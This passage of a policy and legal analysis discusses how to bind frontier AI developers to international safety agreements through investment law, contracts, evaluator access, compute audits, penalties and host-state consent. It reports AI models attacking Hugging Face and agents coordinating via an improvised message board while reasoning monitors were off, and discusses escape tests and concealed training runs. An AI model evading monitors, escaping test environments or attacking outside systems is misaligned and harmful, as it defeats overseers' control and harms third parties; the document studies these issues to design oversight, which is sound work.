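The parties could instead choose UNCITRAL's arbitration rules, which don't require an investment, and agree to add its new procedural provisions. The April text of these provisions, *Draft supplementary provisions on the conduct of proceedings* (2026), lets a tribunal order a party, while the case continues, not to take action likely to cause imminent harm. The claimant must have a reasonable chance of winning. It must also show that money could not adequately repair the harm and that the harm substantially outweighs the burden of the order on the other side.

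A tribunal could use this power to halt a training run. The state might have to provide security, and might have to compensate the developer if the tribunal later decided the order was unjustified. These requirements are a fair protection for developers, but they could deter a poorer country from requesting an order.

States make standing offers because they want foreign investment. A developer would need some comparable reason, such as entry to the participating states' markets.

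### Would a government have to pay for a pause?

Investment treaties could also work against AI safety if developers or their shareholders used them to claim compensation for a forced pause. Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations shows how this might happen.

In late 2010 Germany extended the operating lives of its reactors. A few months later, after the Fukushima disaster, it shut eight of them and decided to close the rest by 2022. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned energy company, took Germany to ICSID in 2012 under the Energy Charter Treaty. It alleged indirect expropriation, unfair treatment and discrimination, and claimed €4.7 billion, according to UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*.

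Vattenfall and three German companies also sued in the German courts. In 2016, the Federal Constitutional Court largely accepted the phase-out but found that the companies deserved compensation for some of their losses. In 2020, it ruled that the government's attempt to compensate them was inadequate. According to Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*, the court confirmed that the company suffered discrimination because competitors could use their remaining production rights in their own plants and it could not.

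In March 2021 Germany agreed to pay four energy companies €2.428 billion (Shiralkar 2021, *Vattenfall Dispute Settled*). Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The money was largely for electricity the companies could no longer sell, and partly for investments they had made when Germany extended the reactors' lives (Greentech Media, *Germany Settles Nuclear Phase-Out Legal Disputes for $2.9B*). Vattenfall dropped its ICSID case before the tribunal decided whether Germany had broken the treaty.

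The settlement is therefore weak evidence about investment law, because RWE, EnBW and E.ON were also paid even though they could not use an investment treaty against their own government. Vattenfall's claim may have put extra pressure on Germany, but the constitutional rulings would have required some payment anyway.

#### Who could sue

An American developer can't bring an investment claim against the United States, because it isn't a foreign investor there, but its foreign shareholders might be able to. For example, the free trade agreement between the United States and Singapore contains a standing offer to arbitrate with investors, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has invested in Anthropic. Some treaties would exclude such a shareholder. The Morocco–Nigeria treaty doesn't protect portfolio investments, which are usually small holdings without control.

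American developers could also sue other governments that stopped them from running data centres or selling models. Their rights would vary a lot by country. The United States has an investment treaty that offers arbitration with Poland, but no such treaty with Germany, France or Britain. A developer might have better rights if it invested through a subsidiary in a third country, though tribunals have dismissed claims by companies that restructured after they foresaw the dispute.

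#### What a claimant would have to show

A six-month pause is unlikely to count as expropriation, because the developer would keep its models, chips and staff and could resume training afterwards. In *Burlington*, the tribunal held that even Ecuador's windfall tax was not expropriation by itself, since it did not substantially deprive the company of its investment as a whole (IISD's *Burlington v. Ecuador*). A permanent ban on training frontier models would be legally riskier for the government, because it could destroy most of a developer's value.

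The fair and equitable treatment standard is the bigger risk. The *Perenco* tribunal found that the same tax breached it once the rate reached 99%. A developer would have the strongest case if a government had approved a model, encouraged the company to build a data centre for it, and then withdrew its approval without new evidence. Germany was vulnerable partly because it had only recently extended the reactors' lives. If a safety agreement provides for approvals, each one should state that the government may withdraw it when new risks appear.

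A pause that stopped only foreign developers, or exempted one favoured company, would also invite the kind of discrimination complaint that Vattenfall made. A pause on every developer above a certain computing threshold would be much easier to defend.

Governments often win these cases. In 2016 Uruguay defeated a claim by the tobacco company Philip Morris over health warnings and other packaging rules, because the tribunal accepted that the rules protected public health. AI risks are harder to prove than the risks of smoking, so a tribunal might defer less to a government that paused AI development.

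The cost could still discourage a government from acting. The earlier example assumed that a conditional pause would cost a developer $5 billion. If the developer claimed that amount and settled for about 30% of it, the same share Vattenfall received of its claim, the government would pay roughly $1.5 billion. The United States could afford that, but a small country hosting a large data centre might hesitate.

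### An exception for safety measures

States can reduce this risk by adding an exception to the safety treaty:

> A measure that a party applies in good faith and without discrimination, and that it considers necessary to prevent serious harm from an AI model, does not breach any investment treaty between the parties. The party owes no compensation under those treaties for the measure.

"Considers necessary" leaves the judgment mainly to the government, so a tribunal would ask whether the government acted in good faith rather than assess the danger itself. Many American treaties, including the one with Singapore, use similar wording for essential security interests. A government could abuse this wording to cripple a foreign competitor, so the clause still lets a tribunal test for good faith and discrimination.

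Exceptions with weaker wording can be almost useless. The Morocco–Nigeria treaty lets states take environmental and social measures they consider appropriate, but only if the measures are "otherwise consistent" with the treaty. IISD expects tribunals to show great deference to states under this provision. Read literally, though, the exception adds little, because a measure consistent with the treaty doesn't need one.

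The sentence on compensation also matters. *Eco Oro v. Colombia* concerned a mining ban in high-altitude wetlands. In 2021 a majority of the tribunal decided that an environmental exception allowed Colombia to impose the ban but did not free it from paying compensation. The company eventually received nothing because it failed to prove its loss, an outcome drafters should not count on in other cases.

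The exception would change older investment treaties only between states that had accepted the safety treaty. Shareholders from other countries would keep their rights. States could cover more treaties by adding similar language to UNCITRAL's planned reform treaty, whose drafts already have provisions on shareholder claims and the right to regulate. But *ISDS Reform Without Remedy* (Mehranvar, 2025) reported procedural disputes and differing positions in the talks on such issues. None of this would affect claims under national constitutions, which helped the three German companies get paid.

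The developer should also waive investment claims over measures taken under the safety agreement, for itself and every company it controls. Its largest shareholders could waive theirs too. Small shareholders are harder to bind, especially once the developer's shares trade on a stock exchange, where anyone can buy them.

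## Drafting the obligation so that a breach is found and paid for

A waiver, like any other contractual promise, normally binds only the companies that sign it, and a frontier developer is usually a group of companies. One may own the model weights, another may rent the computing power, and a third may employ the researchers. The drafter should therefore start by identifying which of them need to sign.

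### Who signs

The parent company should sign because it controls its subsidiaries. But its signature doesn't automatically bind them, and a government that wins an award against the parent usually can't collect from a subsidiary's bank account. The subsidiaries that hold the weights, the computing contracts and most of the revenue should therefore sign too, and each should accept liability for a breach by any company in the group. The parent should also promise that any new subsidiary will sign before it receives a covered model.

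In 2025, OpenAI sought to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have objected. Both obtained undertakings from OpenAI before the restructuring went ahead. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out these undertakings.

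The California document is much closer to a binding contract than the promises companies made in Washington and Seoul. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But its only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, even though several clauses describe what the new corporation "will" do, such as publish a yearly report on its progress towards OpenAI's mission. If the corporation failed to publish the report, California would probably have to sue the nonprofit for not making it do so. That could work while the nonprofit controls the corporation, but this control depends on a special class of shares that the nonprofit's board may give up.

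Foreign governments have no rights under either set of undertakings. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the attorney general as representing the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Someone in Kenya is therefore a beneficiary, but has to rely on an official elected in Delaware for representation.

#### What directors may promise

The board should approve the agreement in a formal resolution, so that nobody can argue that an executive had no authority to sign it. Many American developers are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law lets directors make long contracts that bind later boards, such as a 20-year lease. Judges are more suspicious of a contract that gives an outsider the board's basic power to run the company. A promise to stop a training run under stated conditions is therefore legally safer than a clause that gives an evaluator a veto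 over "all safety decisions".

Directors have to advance shareholders' interests, but courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. A board could easily defend signing an agreement to gain access to foreign markets. A harder problem arises if the directors later work out that the company would make more money by breaking the agreement and paying damages. Courts generally treat a breach of contract as a business decision, so the directors' duties may not stop them from breaking the agreement, and may even give them a reason to do it.

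Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit in the company's charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty gives them a legal defense for keeping an expensive safety promise. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, so outsiders cannot use it to make the company do anything.

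OpenAI's undertakings go further. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested two delays. Not For Private Gain is an advocacy group that considers OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public.

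The same group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. It also noted that OpenAI had one year to name a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board and had not done so after ten months. The California document sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

#### Buyers and successors

The California Attorney General is entitled to 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, and can hire experts to study the deal at the nonprofit's expense, but the clause provides no express power to veto it.

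A contract with an international body needs something stronger, because its duties could disappear in a sale. When two companies merge, the surviving company normally takes on the contracts of both. When a company sells only its assets, the buyer generally takes on only the contracts it agrees to accept, and model weights are files that a developer can sell, license or copy in a day. The agreement could say:

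> The developer shall not transfer or license the weights of a covered model until the recipient has signed this agreement. If the developer breaks this rule, it is liable for whatever the recipient does with the model.

Cloud companies that only store the weights could sign a shorter version that requires them to keep records and obey a stop order.

### What the developer promises

"We will manage severe risks responsibly" would fit into almost any company's safety framework. A tribunal would have to decide which risks are severe and what a responsible company would do about them, and the developer would arrive with several hundred pages showing how hard it had tried. A testable version of part of this promise might read:

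> At least 30 days before first using a covered model for anything except testing, the developer shall give the evaluator full access to it. The evaluator shall run each of the ten escape tests in Annex A five times. If the model gets out of the test environment in any run, the developer shall use it only for testing until a corrected version has passed all fifty runs.

The trigger is the model's first use, the deadline is 30 days before that, and the test is whether the model got out. An outsider with the usage logs and the test results could tell whether the developer had complied without judging whether it had behaved responsibly.

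A model that escapes in 2% of attempts has a 36% chance of getting through fifty runs without escaping. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand, the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs with no escapes. Automated tests may be cheap enough to run that many times. The body should set the required number of runs in its rules, where it can raise it. The annex should fix the prompts, tools and computing power for each run, since a developer could otherwise dispute every result.

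A bad result also doesn't always mean that a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that can't do the task in a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests starting with an experiment that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts get further with the model's help, and designing practical tests from there. In a contract, a cheap test could trigger a temporary hold, which the developer could end by producing stronger evidence. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best.

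#### Triggers that will cause arguments

Some triggers that sound precise are hard to measure precisely. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's own later estimate, based on benchmark scores, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty. If a contract required a pause when AI doubled the speed of research, each side could find a respectable expert to support its view of whether that had happened.

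A date is much easier to check. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. Amodei has proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The developer's logs would show when each model started this work, though the contract would have to define "improve" to cover both writing training code and designing experiments.

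Computing power is also a good trigger, but it needs a careful definition. As Scholefield and colleagues note, researchers disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or also later training and use. A contract should count all training. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the limit, give the next stage another name, and continue.

The verbs in an obligation also matter, because a company that "may" do something can decide not to without breaching it. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework provides for work with third parties on evaluations. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, says the company "may solicit and obtain input".

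### How someone finds a breach

#### Evaluators inside the company

The evidence is fairly encouraging about evaluators' honesty but less so about their access. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in an Anthropic risk report and said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish both reviews.

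But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, according to Brinsa, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

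OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangement but thought it fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

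These terms might be acceptable for a public report, but they would be useless for enforcement because a tribunal can't base an award on redacted text. The contract should require a redacted report for the public and a complete one for the international body and any tribunal. It should also give the developer five working days to answer an evaluator's question in writing, and let the tribunal assume that a missing answer would have hurt the developer's case.

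Independence is harder to secure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. If Accenture came to rely on Anthropic for much of its evaluation business, it would have a reason to evaluate Anthropic leniently. The developer should pay the international body, which should choose and pay the evaluators.

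#### Computing records

Large training runs leave traces in chip purchases, cloud invoices, electricity bills and the software that assigns jobs to chips. The evaluator should get these records from both the developer and its suppliers and compare them.

This works better for big runs than for small ones. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 29 days and would be hard to leave out of the accounts. A run of 10^24 operations would take the same chips about seven hours, and a developer could easily hide it among its ordinary experiments. A developer might also describe training as customer use, because the records show more clearly how long the chips were busy than what they were doing. Anthropic has said that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

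#### Incident reports

A developer can't report an incident that it hasn't noticed. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public. In May, a team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages on an improvised board but had not understood the significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on those evaluations.

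The model contract's 24-hour deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident. On these facts, OpenAI could have argued that the clock didn't start until July. A better clause would start the clock when any employee or monitoring system first records an unexplained connection from a test environment to the outside. It would also make running such a test with the monitors off a separate breach. The body would receive many false alarms, but an engineer could dismiss most of them quickly.

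#### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a breach that the logs don't show, but they can lose their jobs for speaking up. OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", and they accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended its decision (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Outsiders can't easily tell who was right. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

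A contract can make such disputes less likely if the developer agrees that an employee who reports a suspected breach to the body does not violate any duty of confidentiality, whatever the employment contract says. The developer could still dismiss someone who posted its secrets online. SB 53 already protects some safety staff who report to the authorities, but reports to a foreign or international body would need their own clause. Employees should also have the right to enforce that clause, because the body may not want to spend its budget on an employment case.

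### What the developer loses

The body, like the trustee in a pause agreement, usually loses no money when a developer skips a test, so the contract should set in advance how much the developer owes for each kind of breach.

The developer could place that sum with a bank or another third party, which would release it to the body when a tribunal found a breach. The body would not have to search for assets, and the money would be there even if the developer went bankrupt. But if the developer could earn 10% by investing the money in its business and the deposit paid 4%, a $10 billion deposit would cost it $600 million a year. A guarantee from a strong bank would be cheaper and nearly as good.

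Suspending access to chips, cloud computing or a market needs no deposit, and the governments that control the access can act quickly. The last remedy, an order to stop training or using the model, matters most for safety, but the tribunal can't enforce it without a court where the computers are.

#### Taking an award to court

Companies take arbitration seriously because of the New York Convention of 1958. More than 170 states have joined it, including the United States, China, Britain and every member of the EU. The winner can take the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in any of these states where the loser has assets. The court must enforce the award without rehearing the case, and can seize the loser's bank accounts, computers or payments due from customers.

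The developer can resist enforcement only on limited grounds. It might show that the arbitration agreement was invalid, that it had no fair chance to present its case, that the tribunal decided something outside the agreement, or that a court in the country of the arbitration has set the award aside. The enforcing court may also refuse if its own law does not allow arbitration of the subject, or if enforcement would violate its public policy.

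Courts usually interpret the public policy exception narrowly. An American company abandoned work on a paperboard mill in Egypt around the time of the 1967 war, when Egypt broke off relations with the United States and Washington withdrew its funding for the mill. The Egyptian customer won an arbitration award, and the American company argued that enforcing it would conflict with US foreign policy. A US appeals court enforced it anyway in 1974, holding that the exception protects only a country's "most basic notions of morality and justice", not its policy towards another government. A direct government order not to perform the contract would be a harder case.

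Competition law is a more likely obstacle. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 1999 that the main European rule against anticompetitive agreements counts as public policy. European courts could therefore refuse to enforce an arbitral award that upheld an unapproved pause among rival developers, but they would probably enforce one that upheld a testing duty.

Many states, including the United States and China, apply the New York Convention only to commercial relationships. The agreement should therefore state that the relationship is commercial and give the developer something of value in return, such as market access. Unlike the ICSID Convention, the New York Convention isn't limited to awards of money, so it can cover a final order to stop using a model. Courts disagree about whether it covers the temporary orders a tribunal would issue in an emergency.

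### How large the loss has to be

A developer that cares only about money will keep its promise if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught exceeds what it would gain by breaking it. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or $68 billion a year at that rate. A fine of 3% of annual revenue, the AI Act's maximum for breaches of its rules on general-purpose models, would be about $2 billion.

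Suppose breaking the agreement gives the developer a head start worth $5 billion, less than four weeks of revenue, and the chance of detection is 50%. To deter the breach, the loss if caught must then exceed $10 billion. The $2 billion fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

Both assumptions are guesses, so it helps to vary them. The table shows the loss needed to cancel out the gain:

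| Value of the head start | 10% chance of detection | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $5 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion | $5.6 billion |
| $20 billion | $200 billion | $40 billion | $22 billion |

Better detection is usually worth more than a bigger penalty. For the $5 billion head start, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 50% reduces the loss needed to deter a breach by $40 billion, and the evaluators would cost a tiny fraction of that. These figures are slightly too low because they assume that the body wins and collects every time it detects a breach. If it does so only 80% of the time, the loss needed at 50% detection rises from $10 billion to $12.5 billion.

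The head start could be worth far more than $20 billion. In the statement Quartz quoted, Anthropic warned that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". If a company believes that the lead determines who dominates the industry, no sum it could pay will deter it.

An order that takes away the head start works better. If a developer caught breaking the agreement must stop using the model until its rivals catch up, it keeps the $5 billion only if nobody detects the breach. With a 50% chance of detection, its expected gain falls to $2.5 billion, and a payment of just over $5 billion, rather than $10 billion, is enough to deter it. In practice the order wouldn't take away the whole gain, since the developer's engineers would remember what they had learned.

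The law may not allow such large payments. American courts generally enforce a fixed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they can strike down one meant to deter. English law is more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who had overstayed in a free car park. The operator had lost nothing, but the court held that it had a legitimate interest in discouraging overstays. A safety body's interest in preventing an untested model from escaping is surely at least as legitimate. The sum still cannot be out of all proportion to that interest, so the contract should explain how the parties calculated it.

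This arithmetic doesn't work for a catastrophe. If a model killed ten million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output. No developer or insurer could pay that, and payment wouldn't compensate the dead. The threat of such a bill also adds little deterrence, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. Its shareholders would fear $100 trillion in damages no more than $1 trillion. The developer should therefore have to pay when it misses a precaution, such as the 30 days of access before first use, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

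## What the developer's host state can permit, override or undo

Good tests and large penalties won't bind a developer if a government excuses it from complying or forbids it to comply. The best evidence of what happens then comes from deep-sea mining. The Metals Company has contracts with the international seabed regulator, and it has asked a state outside the treaty for permission to mine part of the area those contracts cover.

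### A mining company with two regulators

NORI, one of the company's subsidiaries, signed a 15-year exploration contract with the International Seabed Authority on 22 July 2011. In early 2025 the Authority still had no rules for commercial mining, so NORI could explore but not mine. That March the parent company announced it would apply to the United States instead. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and a 1980 law lets its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license seabed mining in international waters. In April President Trump ordered officials to speed up these permits, and an American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied within days.

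In its statement to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the International Seabed Authority (2026) quoted an acknowledgement in one of the American applications of an overlap with the areas that NORI and its sister company Tonga Offshore Mining hold under contract. It also quoted a June 2025 agreement in which Nauru, NORI's sponsoring state, promised not to dispute, obstruct or interfere with the group's American applications, or with any mining under an American permit, except to defend its own rights or reputation. Greenpeace International, which campaigns against seabed mining, adds that NORI will pay Nauru if TMC USA mines. Nauru therefore has a financial interest in its contractor's sister company mining outside the treaty.

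The Authority responded slowly. On 21 July 2025 its Council asked for information from contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. The following January its Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors, and every one denied being at risk. In March 2026 she asked NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining whether they had helped anyone appropriate part of the seabed outside the convention, done anything inconsistent with their exclusive rights to explore, or shared data from their contract work with outsiders. They had until 31 May to answer, but they gave no substantive answers and sued the Authority instead.

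The lawsuit interrupted the inquiry even though the Chamber never ordered the Authority to suspend it. On 29 June the Chamber's president asked both sides to avoid any step that might undermine a later order. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026) records that the commission, the expert body running the inquiry, stopped the inquiry after taking legal advice. The Chamber's order of 18 July left the Authority free to resume, but by then the commission had finished its meetings. The Council next meets in March 2027, a year after the Authority sent its questions.

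Two days after the order, the Council extended NORI's contract for five years from 22 July 2026 (International Seabed Authority, 2026). Under the Authority's rules, the commission must recommend an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations but something beyond its control has delayed it, or if economic conditions don't yet justify mining. All the applicants blamed the lack of mining rules. The Authority had assured the Chamber that it would treat the extension and the inquiry as entirely separate, according to ITLOS.

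Refusing the extension over an unproven breach would have strengthened NORI's complaint about unfair treatment. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who called the extension a "dangerous precedent", but the Authority made its real mistake much earlier, when it adopted renewal criteria that don't require a contractor to have answered its questions. An AI contract should include that requirement for renewal.

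The American route also stayed open. NOAA certified one of TMC USA's exploration applications, and conservation groups sued over this on 30 September (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). They argue that NOAA withheld documents from public review, which is a claim about American procedure, so winning might only delay a licence. In November The Metals Company said it expected a decision by mid-December on its other application, which also covers commercial mining (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). Other companies have also applied, and by October the American claim areas rivalled the Authority's licences in size, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*.

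At the end of 2026, the company has an extended international contract, a pending American application and an unresolved lawsuit against its regulator. Tonga Offshore Mining's contract is due to expire in January 2027 (Fiji Global News). The company says its subsidiaries have complied fully with their contracts, and no court has ruled otherwise.

The company can fall back on either regulator if the other fails it. If the Authority never finishes its mining rules, the company may have an American permit. If other countries refuse to recognise that permit, it still has NORI's contract. The Authority's strongest penalty is to end that contract, which would do the least harm once the company no longer needed it. A frontier developer would be in much the same position if a government outside an AI agreement were willing to permit its work.

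Other states still have some power over such a company, because it needs customers and suppliers. The Metals Company has worked with a smelter in Japan, which is a party to the convention and so may not recognise rights to seabed minerals obtained outside it. Countries in the AI chip supply chain have similar power over AI developers, if they are willing to confront Washington.

### What a sponsoring state owes

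NORI's original application also led to the main legal ruling on how far a state is responsible for a company it sponsors. Nauru told the Authority in 2010 that it could not afford to pay for a serious mining accident. The Council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber what a sponsor would owe, and the judges answered unanimously in an advisory opinion of 1 February 2011.

They held that a sponsoring state must take due care to make its contractor comply, but does not guarantee that the contractor will. Taking due care means passing suitable laws and enforcing them. A contract between the state and the company is not enough alone. The standard rises with the risk of the activity, and measures once adequate can become inadequate as knowledge improves. The state also has duties of its own, such as helping the Authority control mining and applying the precautionary principle.

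If the contractor causes damage, the state is liable only if it failed in one of these duties and that failure caused the damage. The judges rejected the idea that the state should automatically pay whatever the contractor can't. Suppose a developer's model does $30 billion of damage and the developer can pay only $10 billion. Under the seabed rule, a host state that had supervised the developer carefully would owe nothing, and the victims would be $20 billion short. The judges suggested a trust fund to cover such shortfalls. An AI agreement should create one at the start, or make the host state pay what the developer can't.

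Developing countries owe the same care as rich ones. The judges feared that companies would otherwise set up in whichever state supervised them least, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. AI developers could do the same by moving a subsidiary and a data centre to a lenient country.

Nauru's promise not to oppose the American applications seems hard to reconcile with due care. Nauru could reply that it sponsors NORI, not TMC USA. In March 2026 the Council reminded sponsors of the 2011 opinion and asked the Secretary-General to find out how they would keep their contractors within the rules. Nauru answered in June that it could not respond substantively, citing procedural concerns.

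### How a government can defeat a developer's promise

The United States gave The Metals Company another option but did not forbid it to keep its promises to the Authority. A host state can also forbid a developer to keep its promises, and a contract can deal with some ways of doing this better than others.

#### Secrecy and export rules

Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export, even in California. A government could also classify a model or its test results. Foreign evaluators would then need a licence, which officials could refuse or never process.

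The developer should obtain the licences it can before the contract starts, and the international body should employ some evaluators whom the host state is willing to clear. The contract also needs a rule for when access fails:

> If a law or order prevents an evaluation, the developer shall use the model only for testing until the evaluation has taken place.

This works because a rule that keeps inspectors out rarely requires a developer to release anything, so the developer can obey its government and still keep the model on hold. It would also have a strong reason to press officials for the licence.

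#### Compulsory orders and military contracts

A hold fails if the government orders the developer to supply the model. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also protects companies from liability for damages caused by obeying, though a tribunal outside the United States might not apply that protection. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

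A developer can't reasonably promise to disobey such an order. It can promise to notify the body unless the law forbids that, to supply only what the order requires, and to keep its other uses of the model under the contract. But a military contract that the developer signs voluntarily should not excuse it from any duty, because otherwise it could escape its duties by signing one.

#### Nationalisation

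If a government buys or seizes a developer's shares, the company still exists and its contracts normally continue. If the government takes only the weights and the data centres, the company is still bound by its promises but no longer has the model. The rule that anyone who receives the weights must sign the agreement would not stop a government acting under its own law.

National law can slow a seizure. When President Truman took over American steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he needed authority from Congress. But Congress could grant that authority, so the other parties need the state to promise to take on the developer's duties along with its assets.

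#### A law against performance

A legislature could also forbid developers from obeying a foreign safety body. Courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract that is illegal in the country where it has to be performed. In 1920, for example, an English court refused to make a charterer pay the full agreed charge for shipping jute from Calcutta to Barcelona, because payment was due in Spain and Spanish law capped that charge.

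The contract can name the agreement's terms and international law as its governing law. This helps in arbitration, but a judge in the host state will still follow that state's statute. The contract should therefore excuse the developer only from the specific act that the statute forbids, and only for as long as the statute forbids it. The excuse should not apply if the developer asked for the statute. Seabed contracts have a similar principle in their clause on events beyond the contractor's control. The principle matters more for AI because frontier developers are skilled lobbyists.

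### American and Chinese developers

An American developer can usually sign a contract with a foreign body without asking the US government. American companies have decided for themselves whether to give Britain's AI Security Institute unreleased models for testing. The main limits are export controls, secrecy rules, sanctions and competition law. This freedom lets a company sign quickly, but its signature doesn't show what the government will do later.

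A Chinese developer has much less freedom. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An international evaluator might be neither, but a careful company would check with officials first. China also controls exports of some AI technology, and its regulators review many AI services before the public can use them. Chinese companies have joined voluntary commitments such as those made in Seoul, but letting foreigners examine an unreleased model is a much bigger step, and a company seems very unlikely to take it against the government's wishes.

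A Chinese developer's signature would probably mean that its government had agreed, at least for the moment. In that respect it could be worth more than an American developer's. But it would be harder to rely on in a dispute between the company and the state, because the company would have little chance of resisting an order in court. American developers can and do sue their government, though a court might take months to decide and usually gives officials considerable leeway on national security.

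An American company's signature would not be equivalent to a Chinese company's. Chinese negotiators could object that American companies were promising things that Washington had not accepted. American negotiators could object that a Chinese company's promise was in effect the state's, with nobody independent to enforce it. Written consent from both governments would answer much of the first objection and some of the second.

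### An agreement with three sides

The developer, its host state and the international body should all sign. The developer would accept the safety duties in the model contract. The host state would add a clause such as:

> The host state consents to this agreement and shall not prevent or penalise its performance. It shall not order or permit any company in the developer's group to do what the agreement forbids. If it takes control of a covered model, it assumes the developer's duties for that model. The body may bring a claim against the developer, the host state or both.

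This host state would agree not to obstruct the international regulator. That is nearly the reverse of Nauru's promise not to obstruct a company that wanted to bypass the international regulator.

The seabed system already involves three parties, since every private contractor needs a sponsoring state. It failed to stop The Metals Company because the United States, where the company sought permission to mine, had never agreed to be bound. An AI agreement should therefore require consent from the state where the developer's parent company is incorporated and from every state where its group trains covered models or stores their weights. The developer should also promise that no company in its group will seek permission elsewhere for something the agreement prohibits. Applying for that permission should itself be a breach, so that the body overseeing the agreement can act before a dangerous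 training run begins.

The state's consent should take the form of a treaty with the body. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state can't cite its own law to justify breaking a treaty, and the 1986 convention has a similar rule for treaties with international organisations. If Congress later passed a conflicting statute, American courts would apply the statute, but the United States would still be in breach. Other governments could then bring a claim and lawfully withdraw the benefits they had offered. An act of Congress approving the agreement would be better still, because developers could rely on it in American courts.

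The body would have less power over the state than over the developer, though both would be signatories. It could collect money from the developer through the bank guarantee and the New York Convention. It could also get a ruling against the state, but government property is usually immune from seizure, and no one will suspend the Pentagon's access to computing power. The realistic penalty would be for other participating states to stop recognising the developer's safety certificate or restrict its sales, which would put pressure on the government through a company it presumably wants to succeed.

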